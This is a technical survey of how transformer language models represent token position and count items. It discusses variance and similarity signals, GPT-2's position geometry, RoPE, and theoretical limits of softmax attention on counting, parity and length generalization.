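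The feed-forward layer can't restore a difference that rounding has removed, but a more precise format can preserve it. In float32, which has 24 significant binary digits, neighbouring values of 1/*t* stay distinct up to an index of about 11.8 million. Spreading the information over several entries can also preserve the difference. For example, a second head could write 1.1/*t* into another entry, where the rounding boundaries fall in different places. Indices 190 and 191 round to the same value in the first entry but to different values in the second. With thousands of entries in each vector, the format alone doesn't rule out an exact index at long lengths.

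Uneven attention is a problem at any precision. The head measures the total of the other tokens' weights relative to the start token's, which equals the number of other tokens only if all the weights are the same. Suppose each token's weight varies independently by about 10% because the scores depend slightly on content. At index 1,000, the total then varies by about 0.1 × √999, or 3 tokens. Converting 1/*t* to *t* also magnifies errors by a factor of *t*², so at index 1,000 the feed-forward layer needs 1/*t* to within 0.0000005 to round to the right integer.

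The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues also left layer normalization out of the theorem, arguing that a model can bypass it. In a further theorem, they showed how later layers could turn the index into a distance between tokens. If the query at index *t* contains (1, −*t*) and the key at index *i* contains (*i*, 1), the dot product of these entries is *i* − *t*.

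They then compared the attention weights of trained models with about 107 million parameters. Models without a positional encoding were most similar to those with T5's relative biases, and least similar to those with sinusoidal embeddings or RoPE. This suggests that the trained models use the distance between tokens more than a token's index. The evidence is indirect, because a model could compute the index first and produce the same attention pattern from it.

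### Variance and similarity

A model doesn't need a specially designed head to have some information about position. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), Chi, Fan and colleagues studied a model without an encoding whose weights were still random. In such a model the attention scores are close to zero, so each token takes a nearly even average of the tokens up to and including itself. Averages of more independent terms vary less. If the vectors have *d* entries and the initial weights have standard deviation σ, each entry of the attention output at index *m* has variance

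d²σ⁴/*m*.

The variance at index 100 is thus one hundredth of the variance at index 1. Layer normalization only partly removes this difference, because the model adds the attention output to the token's own vector, whose variance doesn't depend on the index. The proportion between the two parts therefore changes with *m*.

Chi and colleagues fed the untrained model sequences of 512 random vectors and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict each vector's position. Always guessing 256 would be wrong by 128 tokens on average. The probe's average error was smaller, and it fell as they added layers. In a model they had fully trained on text, the variance in the lowest layer still followed the formula closely, but the variance in higher layers departed from it.

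This account also explains why probes become less accurate further into the text, since the variance hardly changes between neighbouring late tokens. The relative gap is 1/(*m* + 1), as in the 1/*t* construction, but a probe has to estimate the variance from a single vector. With 768 independent, normally distributed entries, the relative standard error of that estimate is √(2/768), or about 5%. At index 500 this amounts to 25 tokens, so the variance of one attention output is a coarse signal even without rounding. The signal also depends on the tokens being different, because averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce their variance.

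Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose that the similarity between tokens' vectors carries the position information. Under a causal mask, the averages at indices 10 and 11 share ten tokens, so they should point in nearly the same direction. If the token vectors are unrelated, of equal length and evenly weighted, the cosine similarity between the averages at index *k* and a later index *n* is √(*k*/*n*). This gives 0.95 for indices 10 and 11 and 0.71 for 10 and 20, but 0.9995 for 1,000 and 1,001, so adjacent indices also become harder to tell apart by similarity as the index grows.

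They trained six-layer models with 10.6 million parameters on four tasks that require position, such as reversing a string of digits or finding where a digit first occurs. Their score is the share of comparisons in which the nearer of two earlier tokens has the more similar vector. A score of 1 means that similarity puts all the earlier tokens in the right order of distance, and random vectors score about 0.5. They also calculated the score for an ordering by variance. Averaged over the four tasks, the scores were:

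| Signal | Token vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Variance | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Variance gives a better ordering than similarity at the first layer's output, which fits Chi and colleagues' finding that their formula holds best there. Similarity is better in all later layers.

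Zuo and colleagues also trained probes to predict a token's position from the whole vector, its variance, or its similarity to the vector at the last position. They used sequences of 32 tokens and, to prevent the probes from memorizing particular inputs, trained them on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4. Similarity gave the lowest error in almost every layer, both before and after the models' training. In the trained models, variance gave a higher error than the whole vector from the second layer on.

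This comparison somewhat favours similarity, because the last vector gives that probe a fixed reference point that the other two lack. Most tokens in the model could not use this reference, since the causal mask prevents them from attending to later tokens. The comparison therefore shows what the model could compute about the other tokens at the last position, not what each token's vector encodes about its own index.

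Most of the models solved their tasks with more than 90% accuracy, but none of the probes was perfect. Zuo and colleagues conclude that neither variance nor similarity is likely to be the full explanation. Neither they nor Chi and colleagues changed the signal inside a model to test whether its output changed too.

### Position vectors in GPT-2

After training, the rows of GPT-2's learned position table lie along a smooth curve, a helix when plotted along the table's main directions. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that a curve of this kind persists through most of the network. They ran about 6,400 texts through the model and split each vector into four parts:

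vector = overall mean + position part + text part + remainder.

The position part for index 50 is the average of the vectors at index 50 across all the texts, minus the overall mean. The text part is the average of the vectors at all positions in one text, minus the overall mean. The remainder contains whatever depends on both position and text, including the token's identity.

In GPT-2, the position parts occupy only about 11 or 12 dimensions and are nearly at right angles to the text parts. A later layer could therefore read the position with little interference from the topic of the text. Song and Zhong found the same curve when they ran computer code through GPT-2, which was trained on ordinary language. The position part is much smaller in models with other encodings. Its size relative to the full vectors, after subtracting the mean, was 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi,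 and 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses RoPE.

A smooth curve encodes approximate position better than exact position. The ten slowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the pattern of similarities between GPT-2's position parts, and none of them completes more than four and a half cycles over the sequence, so neighbouring indices have almost the same position part. The curve is also an average over 6,400 texts, which reduces independent variation between texts by a factor of 80. Two indices can therefore be clearly separate on the curve even if a probe couldn't separate them in a single text.

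A small model that Song and Zhong trained on addition did not have the smooth curve. Its position information was sharper than GPT-2's, with the ten slowest frequencies accounting for only about half of its pattern. Sharper differences between neighbouring positions would be useful for adding numbers, because each digit's place matters and the next place plays a different role. However, the position information did not carry over to other lengths. The model scored above 99% on numbers of the lengths it had trained on, but averaged below 20% on numbers of fewer than five digits.

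They also split GPT-2's attention scores into the contributions of the different parts. In heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, the contribution from the two position parts dominated. Since the score is the sum of these contributions, the heads do use the position parts. But this calculation only breaks down the model's existing scores, and does not measure how its predictions would change with a different position.

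Individual neurons in the feed-forward layers can also respond to position. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models that, like GPT-2, learn a table of position vectors. They found neurons whose activity depended mostly on the token's index rather than on the text. In the smaller models, sets of these neurons indicated ranges of positions. A neuron that is active over a whole range gives a coarse index, but several with overlapping ranges could narrow it down. The activity of these neurons alone doesn't establish that the model's predictions depend on them.

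### Absolute position in RoPE models

RoPE makes attention scores depend only on distance, but the attention weights in a causal model still depend on the index. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces this to the sum that softmax divides by, which gains a term with each token. If all the scores are equal, a token three places back gets a weight of 1/10 from the token at index 10 and 1/100 from the token at index 100.

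The first token can also help a model track position. It can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on which token it is. If every text begins with the same start token, later heads can use that vector as a fixed reference.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* measures how much absolute position information a head has. It starts with a model that predicts the head's attention from distance, then measures how much adding the index improves the prediction. The distance model has to be flexible because RoPE's scores are sums of cosines, which a straight line fits badly. With a straight line, part of the effect of distance would be wrongly attributed to the index. A positive result shows that some absolute position information is present, but not that it is precise enough to identify a single token.

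Without the causal mask, RoPE leaves much less of the index in the vectors. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) tests this on versions of NeoBERT, a model that attends in both directions, with sequences of 512 tokens. The R² of probes for the index was:

| Encoding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
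| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Relative positions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Absolute embeddings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

(For absolute embeddings in the last layer, the text of the paper gives 0.34 instead of 0.24.)

The indices 1 to 512 have a standard deviation of about 148, so an R² of 0.32, the best result for RoPE, corresponds to a typical error of about 122 tokens, not much better than always guessing the middle. Even an R² of 0.99 corresponds to an error of about 15 tokens. If such errors are normally distributed around zero, only about 3% of the predictions round to the right index. The probes on the model with absolute embeddings recover a good estimate from the early layers, but these figures don't show that they recover the exact index, although the model receives it as input.

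Dai and Fan's readouts on lists of identical items were far more precise, but they may reflect the count rather than the index.

### Changing the position vectors

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, changed the position information inside several models and measured the effect. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different position encodings on sequences of 2,048 tokens. They calculated the position vector for each index by averaging the model's vectors at that index over 32,000 texts.

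After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct position vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors were spread evenly over all positions. In a version where each token could attend only to the last 512 tokens, the number of distinct position vectors grew by about 512 with each layer. Position information appears to spread from the first tokens to later ones.

To test this, they removed parts of what the first few tokens pass on through attention. They did the same in three larger models, all of which use RoPE. The table gives the resulting perplexity:

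| Model | Unchanged | Everything removed | Position vector removed | Only its index-specific part removed | Content removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, no encoding | 7.56 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 | 8.20 |
| TinyLlama, RoPE | 6.06 | 11.98 | 12.28 | >1,000 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 16.27 | 17.20 | >1,000 | 17.6 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 8.03 | 37.92 | >1,000 | 42.27 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 9.51 | 217.13 | 8.09 |

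In the model without a positional encoding, the position vectors of the first tokens are essential. When they were removed, the position vectors beyond index 256 no longer resembled the originals. Removing the first tokens' content had little effect, and removing the position vectors of tokens 4 to 256 raised perplexity only to 13.36.

The results for the RoPE models are harder to interpret. Removing only the index-specific part did far more damage than removing the whole position vector, which includes that part. The smaller removal leaves the average position vector in place. The first tokens usually receive a large share of the attention, so this average is probably added to every later token in an amount that did not occur in training. If so, the perplexities above 1,000 mostly measure this disruption rather than the loss of position. In Llama-3-8B and Yi-9B, removing the content was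 also about as harmful as removing the position vector.

In a more informative experiment, Dong and colleagues replaced the position vectors instead of deleting them. In the fourth layer of the model without a position encoding, they stretched the sequence of position vectors to twice its length, so that a token near index 2,000 received roughly the vector that had belonged to index 1,000. They left the first four tokens unchanged and made the new vectors 10% larger. On books cut to 4,096 tokens, twice the trained length, perplexity fell from over 1,000 to 15.58. The vectors therefore affect the model's predictions.

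At the original length of 2,048 tokens, the same edit shifted the position vectors of late tokens by about a thousand places but raised perplexity only from 11.92 to 13.54. Later layers partly reversed the stretching, which may have reduced the effect. Even so, predicting ordinary text seems to require position vectors in a familiar range and order, while large errors in the index itself seem to do little harm.

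## Can softmax attention recover an exact count up to a fixed length?

Because softmax attention gives only proportions, a transformer needs more information to count, such as the length of the text or a token that occurs exactly once. With that information, even a single attention layer can give exact counts for texts up to a chosen length. But as that length increases, the model needs larger weights, more neurons or output vectors, or more precise arithmetic.

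### Proportions and totals

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the obstacle with the strings "10" and "1100". In a model without a causal mask or positional encoding, the attention output depends only on the ratio of zeros to ones, which is the same in both strings. Every 0 therefore has the same vector in "10" as in "1100", and so does every 1. The next layer starts from the same vectors in the same proportions, so even with more or wider layers, the model can compute the share of digits that are ones but not how many there are.

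A causal mask makes it possible to distinguish strings with the same proportion of ones, but only from the second layer on. If each token averages evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first layer gives the share of ones so far. These shares are 1 and 1/2 for "10", and 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 for "1100", so the last token has the value 1/2 in both strings. A second layer that averages these values gives 0.75 for "10" and about 0.79 for "1100".

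There are two direct ways to turn a share into a count. One is to multiply it by the length of the text, so that a share of 3/8 in a text of eight tokens gives 3. The other is to compare the items with an anchor token, which occurs exactly once. Suppose each item has an attention weight of 1 before normalization and the anchor has a weight of γ. With *n* items, their combined share is

n/(n + γ),

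and one more item raises it by

γ/((n + γ)(n + 1 + γ)).

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, base their analysis on these two formulas. For γ = 10 they give:

| Count *n* | Share of the items | Step to *n* + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0909 | 0.0758 |
| 10 | 0.5000 | 0.0238 |
| 50 | 0.8333 | 0.0027 |
| 100 | 0.9091 | 0.00082 |
| 1,000 | 0.9901 | 0.0000098 |

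The step from 100 to 101 is about 92 times smaller than the step from 1 to 2. In exact arithmetic the count can still be recovered, because a share of *t* corresponds to a count of γt/(1 − t). The 1/*t* signal for a token's index (here *t* is the index) works the same way, with the start token as the anchor and all other tokens as the items.

A larger γ makes the steps more even. With γ = 20,000, the step from 1 to 2 is 0.0000500 and the step from 100 to 101 is 0.0000495. However, all the steps are tiny, so a later layer needs large weights to magnify them.

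### Long runs of the same token

At finite precision, the shares for neighbouring counts eventually round to the same value. For γ = 10, the shares for 44 and 45 items are 0.8148 and 0.8182, and both round to 0.8164 in bfloat16. Storing the anchor's share, γ/(n + γ), works better. Like 1/*t*, it approaches zero as the count rises, and bfloat16 values are more closely spaced near zero, so neighbouring counts stay distinct past 100.

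Barbero and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call representational collapse. They compare a text with a copy that repeats the last token once more, and show that the final vectors of the two become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that the vectors are bounded and that the effect of the positional encoding fades to zero with distance. It also requires both texts to end in the same token, because the residual stream carries the last token's own vector forward, so different last tokens could keep the final vectors apart.

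So at any fixed precision, there is a length beyond which such a model must give at least one wrong count. The theorem doesn't give that length, so the researchers measured it in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. They asked the model how many ones a string contained and compared the last-layer vectors for a row of ones with and without an extra one. The difference was close to machine precision at about 50 digits. When random digits preceded the final one or two ones, the vectors also converged, but at a greater length. In a similar test on copying a row of ones, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well separated. Gemma uses RoPE, which doesn't guarantee the fading that the proof assumes, so these measurements are evidence about this model rather than a test of the theorem.

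Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, to add up or count rows of ones. Its errors grew quickly with length, and its most common answer by far was 100. The researchers suggest that the model estimates the size of the row and picks a familiar number instead of counting. This pattern doesn't show that collapse caused the errors, because a model with clearly different vectors for 99 and 100 ones could make the same errors if it had never learned to use the difference.

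### A histogram of the text

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, study counting in texts with many different symbols. Their main task, query count, asks how often the last token occurs in the text. For "a a b b a c c d a", the answer is 4. Their first solution builds a histogram:

1. Each symbol has its own coordinate, so a is (1, 0, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on.
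2. An attention head gives all nine tokens equal weight. Its output is (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9).
3. The residual connection preserves the last token's own vector, (1, 0, 0, 0), in a separate set of coordinates.
4. The feed-forward layer has one neuron per symbol. Each multiplies its symbol's share by 9 and subtracts a large number unless the last token is that symbol. Negative results become zero, so only the neuron for a is active, with the value 9 × 4/9 = 4.

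The fourth step uses the length as a constant in the feed-forward weights. The paper writes the attention output as a sum, which would contain the counts themselves, but softmax gives only the counts divided by the length. If the text is repeated, doubling its length from 9 to 18 tokens, the same weights still give 9 × 8/18 = 4, although the correct answer is now 8. A transformer of this design can solve the task for any given length, but no single set of weights solves it for two lengths. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that positional information could supply the length instead.

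The design also needs at least as many dimensions as symbols. (Their theorem for a single head asks for more than twice as many, because of the copy in step 3.) When the vocabulary size *m* is larger than the embedding dimension *d*, the symbols' vectors can't all be at right angles, so counting one symbol also picks up part of the others. If *m* is at least 2*d*, the Welch bound guarantees a pair of unit vectors whose dot product is at least 1/√(2d − 1) in size. In a text of *n* tokens, half of them one symbol of this pair and half the other, the histogram's error is then at least

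n/(2√(2d − 1)).

Yehudai and colleagues state that the error is at least 0.25√n, where n is the length. They get the square root by setting n equal to the dimension *d*. For a model of fixed dimension, the formula gives an error proportional to n. With *d* = 4,096, the error is about n/181, which exceeds one half from 91 tokens on.

This is the worst case for one particular design. If the vectors point in random directions and the other tokens in the text are all different, their contributions partly cancel. The error then has a standard deviation of about √(n/d), which for *d* = 4,096 doesn't reach one half until about 1,000 tokens. A model could also use nearly parallel vectors for words that rarely occur together, and it doesn't have to average over the whole text.

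### Attending only to the matching tokens

CountAttend, the second solution from Yehudai and colleagues, works for any vocabulary size. The last token gives high attention scores to copies of itself and low scores to everything else. If that token occurs seven times, each copy gets a weight of 1/7. A position coordinate that is 1 for the last token and 0 elsewhere makes the attention output equal to that weight. The feed-forward layer then has to convert 1/7 to 7.

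The attention scores have to be far enough apart that the other tokens' combined attention weight is negligible. If the vectors of different symbols are at right angles, a gap of ln(2n) is enough, which is 7.6 for 1,000 tokens and 12.2 for 100,000. If the vectors overlap, the gap between their unscaled dot products is smaller, and the model needs larger weights to make up for it.

Yehudai and colleagues see the main cost in the conversion. They build it from 4*n* neurons and argue that a feed-forward layer with one hidden layer needs a number of neurons proportional to *n*. The construction works, but the argument for the lower bound contains an error. A layer of this kind computes a function made of straight pieces, and their proof requires a new piece for at least every three consecutive counts. Yet with *x* standing for 1/count, the single line

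y = 181.55 − 8,200x

gives every count from 82 to 100 correctly after rounding. In general, a straight line between the points for counts *a* and *b* rises above the curve 1/x by at most (√b − √a)². Shifting it down by half that amount keeps the error below one half as long as √b − √a is less than 1. About √n pieces are therefore enough, and no fewer will approximate the whole curve that closely. For counts up to 10,000, this means roughly 100 neurons instead of several thousand.

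So the width has to grow with the range of counts, but slowly enough that it would hardly constrain a large model. Precision is the tighter limit, because the conversion magnifies errors by about the square of the count, as it does for the index.

They also prove a bound that applies to any method. It concerns the Lipschitz constant *K*, the largest factor by which a change in the input vectors can change the output. Take a text of *n* copies of symbol *u*, and replace the first half of them with symbol *v*. The count of *u* falls by n/2. If the vectors of *u* and *v* are a distance ε apart, the input changes by only ε√(n/2), so *K* must be at least √(n/2)/ε. Since *m* vectors of length at most *R* can't all be far apart in *d* dimensions, *K* must be at least of the order

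(√n/R) · m^(1/d).

For a fixed dimension, the last factor grows with the vocabulary, but it approaches 1 as *d* grows. (The paper's remark that it approaches 1 as *m* grows is mistaken.) With 100,000 symbols it is about 18 for *d* = 4 but only 1.003 for *d* = 4,096, so vocabulary size hardly matters at realistic dimensions. The factor √n isn't specific to attention, since a device that adds 1 for every matching token has a Lipschitz constant of the same order.

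### The most frequent element

Finding how often the most common symbol occurs is harder, because the model has to compare all the counts. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with *h* heads of dimension *d* and *p* bits per number can do this only if *dhp* grows at least in proportion to the smaller of *m* and *n*. This limit holds however large the feed-forward layer is.

In the proof, two people each hold half of the text. They can compute the attention output together by exchanging a few sums, about *dhp* bits in all. From the output they could determine whether any symbol occurs in both halves, a task known to require exchanging about as many bits as there are possible symbols. The attention output must therefore carry about that many bits.

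The theorem bounds how the required number of bits grows with the vocabulary size m, but the bound is loose at practical sizes. In the version of the argument for long texts, the requirement is about m/6 bits, or about 21,000 for a vocabulary of 128,000. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that size. Such a solution does exist when the dimension is at least the vocabulary size. Attention computes the histogram, and a feed-forward layer with about m² neurons finds its maximum. A second attention layer makes the large feed-forward layer unnecessary, because the first layer can find each token's own count and the second can select the largest.

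### Tests of vocabulary size

In the first version of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues trained two-layer models with four heads and dimensions from 8 to 128. The vocabulary ranged from 5 to 150 symbols, and each text was ten times as long as the vocabulary, so that the average count stayed at 10. For each dimension, they recorded the vocabulary size at which accuracy fell below 80%. This size rose roughly in proportion to the dimension on both tasks, as the histogram solution predicts. But text length grew with the vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The 80% threshold also falls short of exact counting.

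A later revision replaces accuracy with the average error divided by the expected count. This makes results comparable across lengths but doesn't show whether the counts are exact. If the expected count is 11, a normalized error of 0.05 means the model is off by 0.55 items on average.

They also tested Gemini 1.5 on lists of numbers, again with an expected count of 10, using 100 lists for each setting. The average error rose with the number of different values in the list. It was lower on lists of the same length that contained only two values, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. This supports an effect of variety better than the training runs do, but it is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because a large model almost certainly has far more dimensions than these lists had different values.

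The same problem affects the tests in the later revision, which use Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini. The test lists have 5 to 30 items and 2, 4 or 8 different values, with ten lists per setting, while the models' vectors have thousands of entries. Gemma's error still increased with length when it could write out its steps before answering. On one list of 20 numbers, it wrote down a 2 that wasn't there and reported seven 2s instead of six. Neither the histogram analysis nor the inversion argument deals with this kind of copying error.

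### How large the weights have to be

Shaffy and colleagues remove vocabulary size from the problem by giving all letters the same vector. Their model, which has one attention head and no feed-forward layer, counts the spaces in a string of spaces and letters. A boundary symbol at the end of the string serves as the anchor, and a linear readout takes the count from that symbol's vector.

Without layer normalization, this model can't count exactly. For a string of *n* spaces and no letters, the readout always has the form

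(αn + γr)/(n + γ),

where α and *r* are the values it gives for a space and for the anchor alone. With no spaces the result is *r*, so *r* must be 0. For the result to equal *n* in all other cases, α would have to be n + γ for every *n*, but α is a single number. It can't be both 1 + γ and 2 + γ.

The model can count the spaces exactly in any string of up to *L* characters if its output is rounded to the nearest integer. For *n* spaces and ℓ letters, one choice of weights gives an output of γn/(n + ℓ + γ). The largest error is L²/(L + γ), which is below one half if γ = 2L². For *L* = 100, γ is then 20,000 and the largest error is 0.4975. The readout has to multiply the spaces' share of the attention by 20,000. This factor is the dot product of the space vector and the readout vector, so each can have a length of √20,000, or about 141. Since γ grows as L², these lengths grow in proportion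 to *L*.

Shaffy and colleagues prove that no choice of weights does fundamentally better. The weights grow because of the division in softmax. If attention added up the weighted vectors without dividing by their total, every space would contribute the same amount, and one fixed set of weights would count exactly at every length.

Layer normalization changes how fast. It can come before attention (pre-normalization) or after it (post-normalization). In its bare form it only centres a vector and sets it to a standard length, while the learned form also rescales each entry by a trained factor, the gain, and adds a trained offset. At a fixed dimension, the smallest possible limit on the length of every trained vector grows as follows:

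| Normalization | Growth with *L* | Factor when *L* doubles | Length that suffices for *L* = 100, *d* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | 2 | 141 |
| Learned, before attention | L | 2 | 84 |
| Bare, after attention | L^(3/2) | 2.83 | 250 |
| Learned, after attention | L^(3/4) | 1.68 | 19 |
| Bare, before attention | Impossible beyond a finite *L* | – | Unclear |

The low cost of learned post-normalization is unexpected, because the count can survive normalization only in the vector's direction. Before normalization, each space moves the vector the same distance along a straight line, apart from the common division by the total, which normalization cancels. Afterwards the vectors lie on an arc, and a suitable readout gives

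n/√(1 + ω²n²),

where ω is the size of one space's contribution relative to the anchor's. If the ratio for all *n* spaces together is 0.1, softmax alone divides by 1.1, whereas post-normalization divides by √1.01, or about 1.005. The arc therefore stays nearly straight for longer, and the readout only needs a magnification of L^(3/2) instead of about L². For *L* = 100 that is 1,000 instead of 20,000.

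In the bare form, the readout vector must supply all of this magnification, because normalization fixes the length of the vector it reads. A learned gain can share the magnification with the readout, so each has to supply only the square root of it, L^(3/4).

Bare pre-normalization causes a different problem. It gives every input vector a length of √d, and in this model the attention scores are dot products of those vectors divided by √d. The scores can then differ by at most 2√d, so γ can't exceed e^(2√d). Once the required γ is above that limit, the steps between counts become too uneven for any linear readout, however large its weights. The longest string the model can handle is on the order of e^(√d). For *d* = 16, the proof gives a range of 27 to 110 characters. For *d* = 4,096, e^(√d) is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the cap matters only for small models. A learned gain removes the cap, as do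 learned query and key matrices, which practically all real transformers have.

### Choosing among counts instead of computing one

A classification readout avoids both the growing weights and the cap. It has a separate vector for each possible count, computes a score with each of them, and chooses the highest. If *t*ₙ is the share of the items for count *n*, one suitable score for the candidate count *c* is

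2t_c·tₙ − t_c².

This equals tₙ² minus the squared distance between tₙ and t_c, so it is highest when *c* is the true count. The shares can be very unevenly spaced as long as no two are equal. All the weights stay below 2.

The readout needs one vector for every count, and the gap between the highest score and the next highest shrinks as the count grows. For γ = 10, when the true count is 1, its score exceeds the score for 2 by 0.0057. When the true count is 100, its score exceeds the score for 101 by only 0.0000007, so a small arithmetic error can give the wrong count the highest score.

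Shaffy and colleagues trained both readouts from random starting weights, using 16 dimensions and bare post-normalization. The linear readout's weights grew with *L*, at or above the predicted range. At *L* = 1,000, the linear readout placed all 1,001 counts on an arc of 0.0002 radians. The classifier spread them over 1.7 radians with vectors no longer than 7, but its smallest winning margin fell from about 0.001 at *L* = 100 to 0.000001 at *L* = 1,000. Every run succeeded up to *L* = 300, but only one of three classifier runs succeeded at *L* = 1,000.

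They also limited the length of every trained vector to a value *B* and searched for the longest string that the linear readout could handle. Without normalization, the maximum string length grew as B^1.00, as the theory predicts. With bare post-normalization it grew as B^0.68, against a predicted B^0.67, and with the learned gain it grew as B^1.00, against a predicted B^1.33. At *B* = 3,000 the trained models reached 10,000 characters, although weights that work for 86,535 exist, so training missed better weights even in this tiny model. When they used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to train the model without normalization, most runs came close to correct rounding but didn't reach it. The vectors became long enough early on, but γ increased far more slowly.

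The theorems also depend on a simplified model. It omits positional encodings and a residual connection as well as the feed-forward layer, and its query, key and value matrices are fixed so that they leave their inputs unchanged. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic. At finite precision, large weights magnify rounding errors along with the count.

### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

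Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) show in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* that adding a feed-forward layer allows different strategies. Their one-layer models must output, for each token, how often its symbol occurs, so the correct answer for "a b a c a" is 3, 1, 3, 1, 3.

In relation-based counting, each token compares itself with all the others and gives matching tokens more weight. A special token at the start of the text also receives attention, and its share falls as the number of matches rises. If the text has a fixed length, this share depends only on the count, whichever symbol is being counted. A single hidden neuron is therefore enough to pass the share to the output layer, which can convert it into a count.

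Without the start token, one neuron can't serve all symbols under softmax, because the count would have to appear along a direction that the symbols share. Attention weights add up to one, so if every symbol has the same value along some direction, the average also has that value, however the weights are distributed. The count then shows up only along directions in which the symbols differ.

Inventory-based counting is an alternative to relation-based counting. Attention mixes the whole text into one vector, and the feed-forward layer uses one neuron per symbol to extract that symbol's share. This is essentially the histogram solution of Yehudai and colleagues. For 32 symbols, it needs 32 hidden neurons, while the relation-based solution needs one.

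Behrens and colleagues trained such models on texts of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32 symbols and found evidence of both strategies in the trained weights. Details such as the start token and the form of attention determine which strategy a model can use. Measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish the two. Because all the texts have the same length, a symbol's share of the text determines its count, and the inventory-based solution can rely on this. The results don't show that this solution would still work if the length varied.

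### What carries over to deep models

Language models have a causal mask, and most also have positional encodings or begin every text with the same start token, so the equivalence of "10" and "1100" doesn't apply to them directly. They also have many heads, which can compare the items with anchors of different weights. The step from *n* to *n* + 1 is largest when γ is close to *n*. For *n* = 100, it is 0.0025 with γ = 100 but only 0.0008 with γ = 10 or γ = 1,000. Together, several heads with different values of γ could thus cover a wide range of counts with less precision than a single head would need to do the same.

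The growth of the weights also applies only partly to language models. When a count is a single token such as "7", the model's last step is a classification among vocabulary entries, for which moderate weights are sufficient, though the shrinking margins remain a concern. If an earlier layer needs the count as a number on an even scale, for example to subtract it from another number, a linear readout could again require large weights, although the feed-forward layers may reduce this growth by straightening the scale first.

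For the most frequent element, Yehudai and colleagues prove their limit only for a single layer, but they conjecture that a small dimension also rules out a solution with two or more layers. For query count, depth helps with the conversion from 1/x because deeper networks can produce more linear pieces from the same number of neurons.

Finite precision affects models of any depth, and Gemma's nearly identical vectors for long rows of ones show that it can matter at lengths that occur in practice. Shaffy and colleagues also found that in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, the vectors for neighbouring counts are closer together at high counts than at low ones. The anchor formula predicts this, but other mechanisms could also produce it. None of the theorems gives a limit near 50 or 100 items for a model of that size, so errors at these lengths could equally come from what the model has learned.

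## Does a learned count carry over to longer inputs?

Training covers a limited range of lengths, but people also use models on longer texts. Length generalization means performing correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Researchers often study it for counting with two questions about strings of 0s and 1s. Parity asks whether the number of 1s is odd, and majority asks whether there are more 1s than 0s. For "10110", with three 1s and two 0s, the answer to both is yes. Both answers depend only on counts, but transformers learn majority fairly easily and usually fail to learn parity.

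### One length or every length

The claim that a transformer "can" solve a counting task may mean that suitable weights exist for each input length, that one set of weights works at all lengths, or that training finds such a set.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) recounts how Rumelhart and colleagues built a feed-forward network in 1986 that computes parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, for strings of any fixed length *n*. Its hidden layer has *n* units, and unit *m* is on if the string contains at least *m* 1s. The output layer adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For "10110", the units are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Rumelhart and colleagues also showed that a network with random starting weights can learn this. But a string of six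 digits needs a sixth unit, which the network for five digits doesn't have. Training can therefore find suitable weights for each length, but no single network of this kind works at all lengths.

### How little a single token can change

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that, in any softmax transformer with fixed weights, replacing one token other than the last changes the final token's vector by at most a constant divided by the length *n*. The bound holds because fixed weights keep the attention scores within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most *r*, no token can receive more than e^r/*n* of the attention. For *r* = 5, this maximum is 0.15 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0015 at 100,000.

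Flipping any digit of a string reverses its parity, so the model has to give opposite answers to two strings whose final vectors are almost the same. As the strings get longer, its probability for "odd" therefore approaches one half in both cases. A recurrent network doesn't have this problem because it reads one token at a time and can reverse a stored state at every 1, however long the string is.

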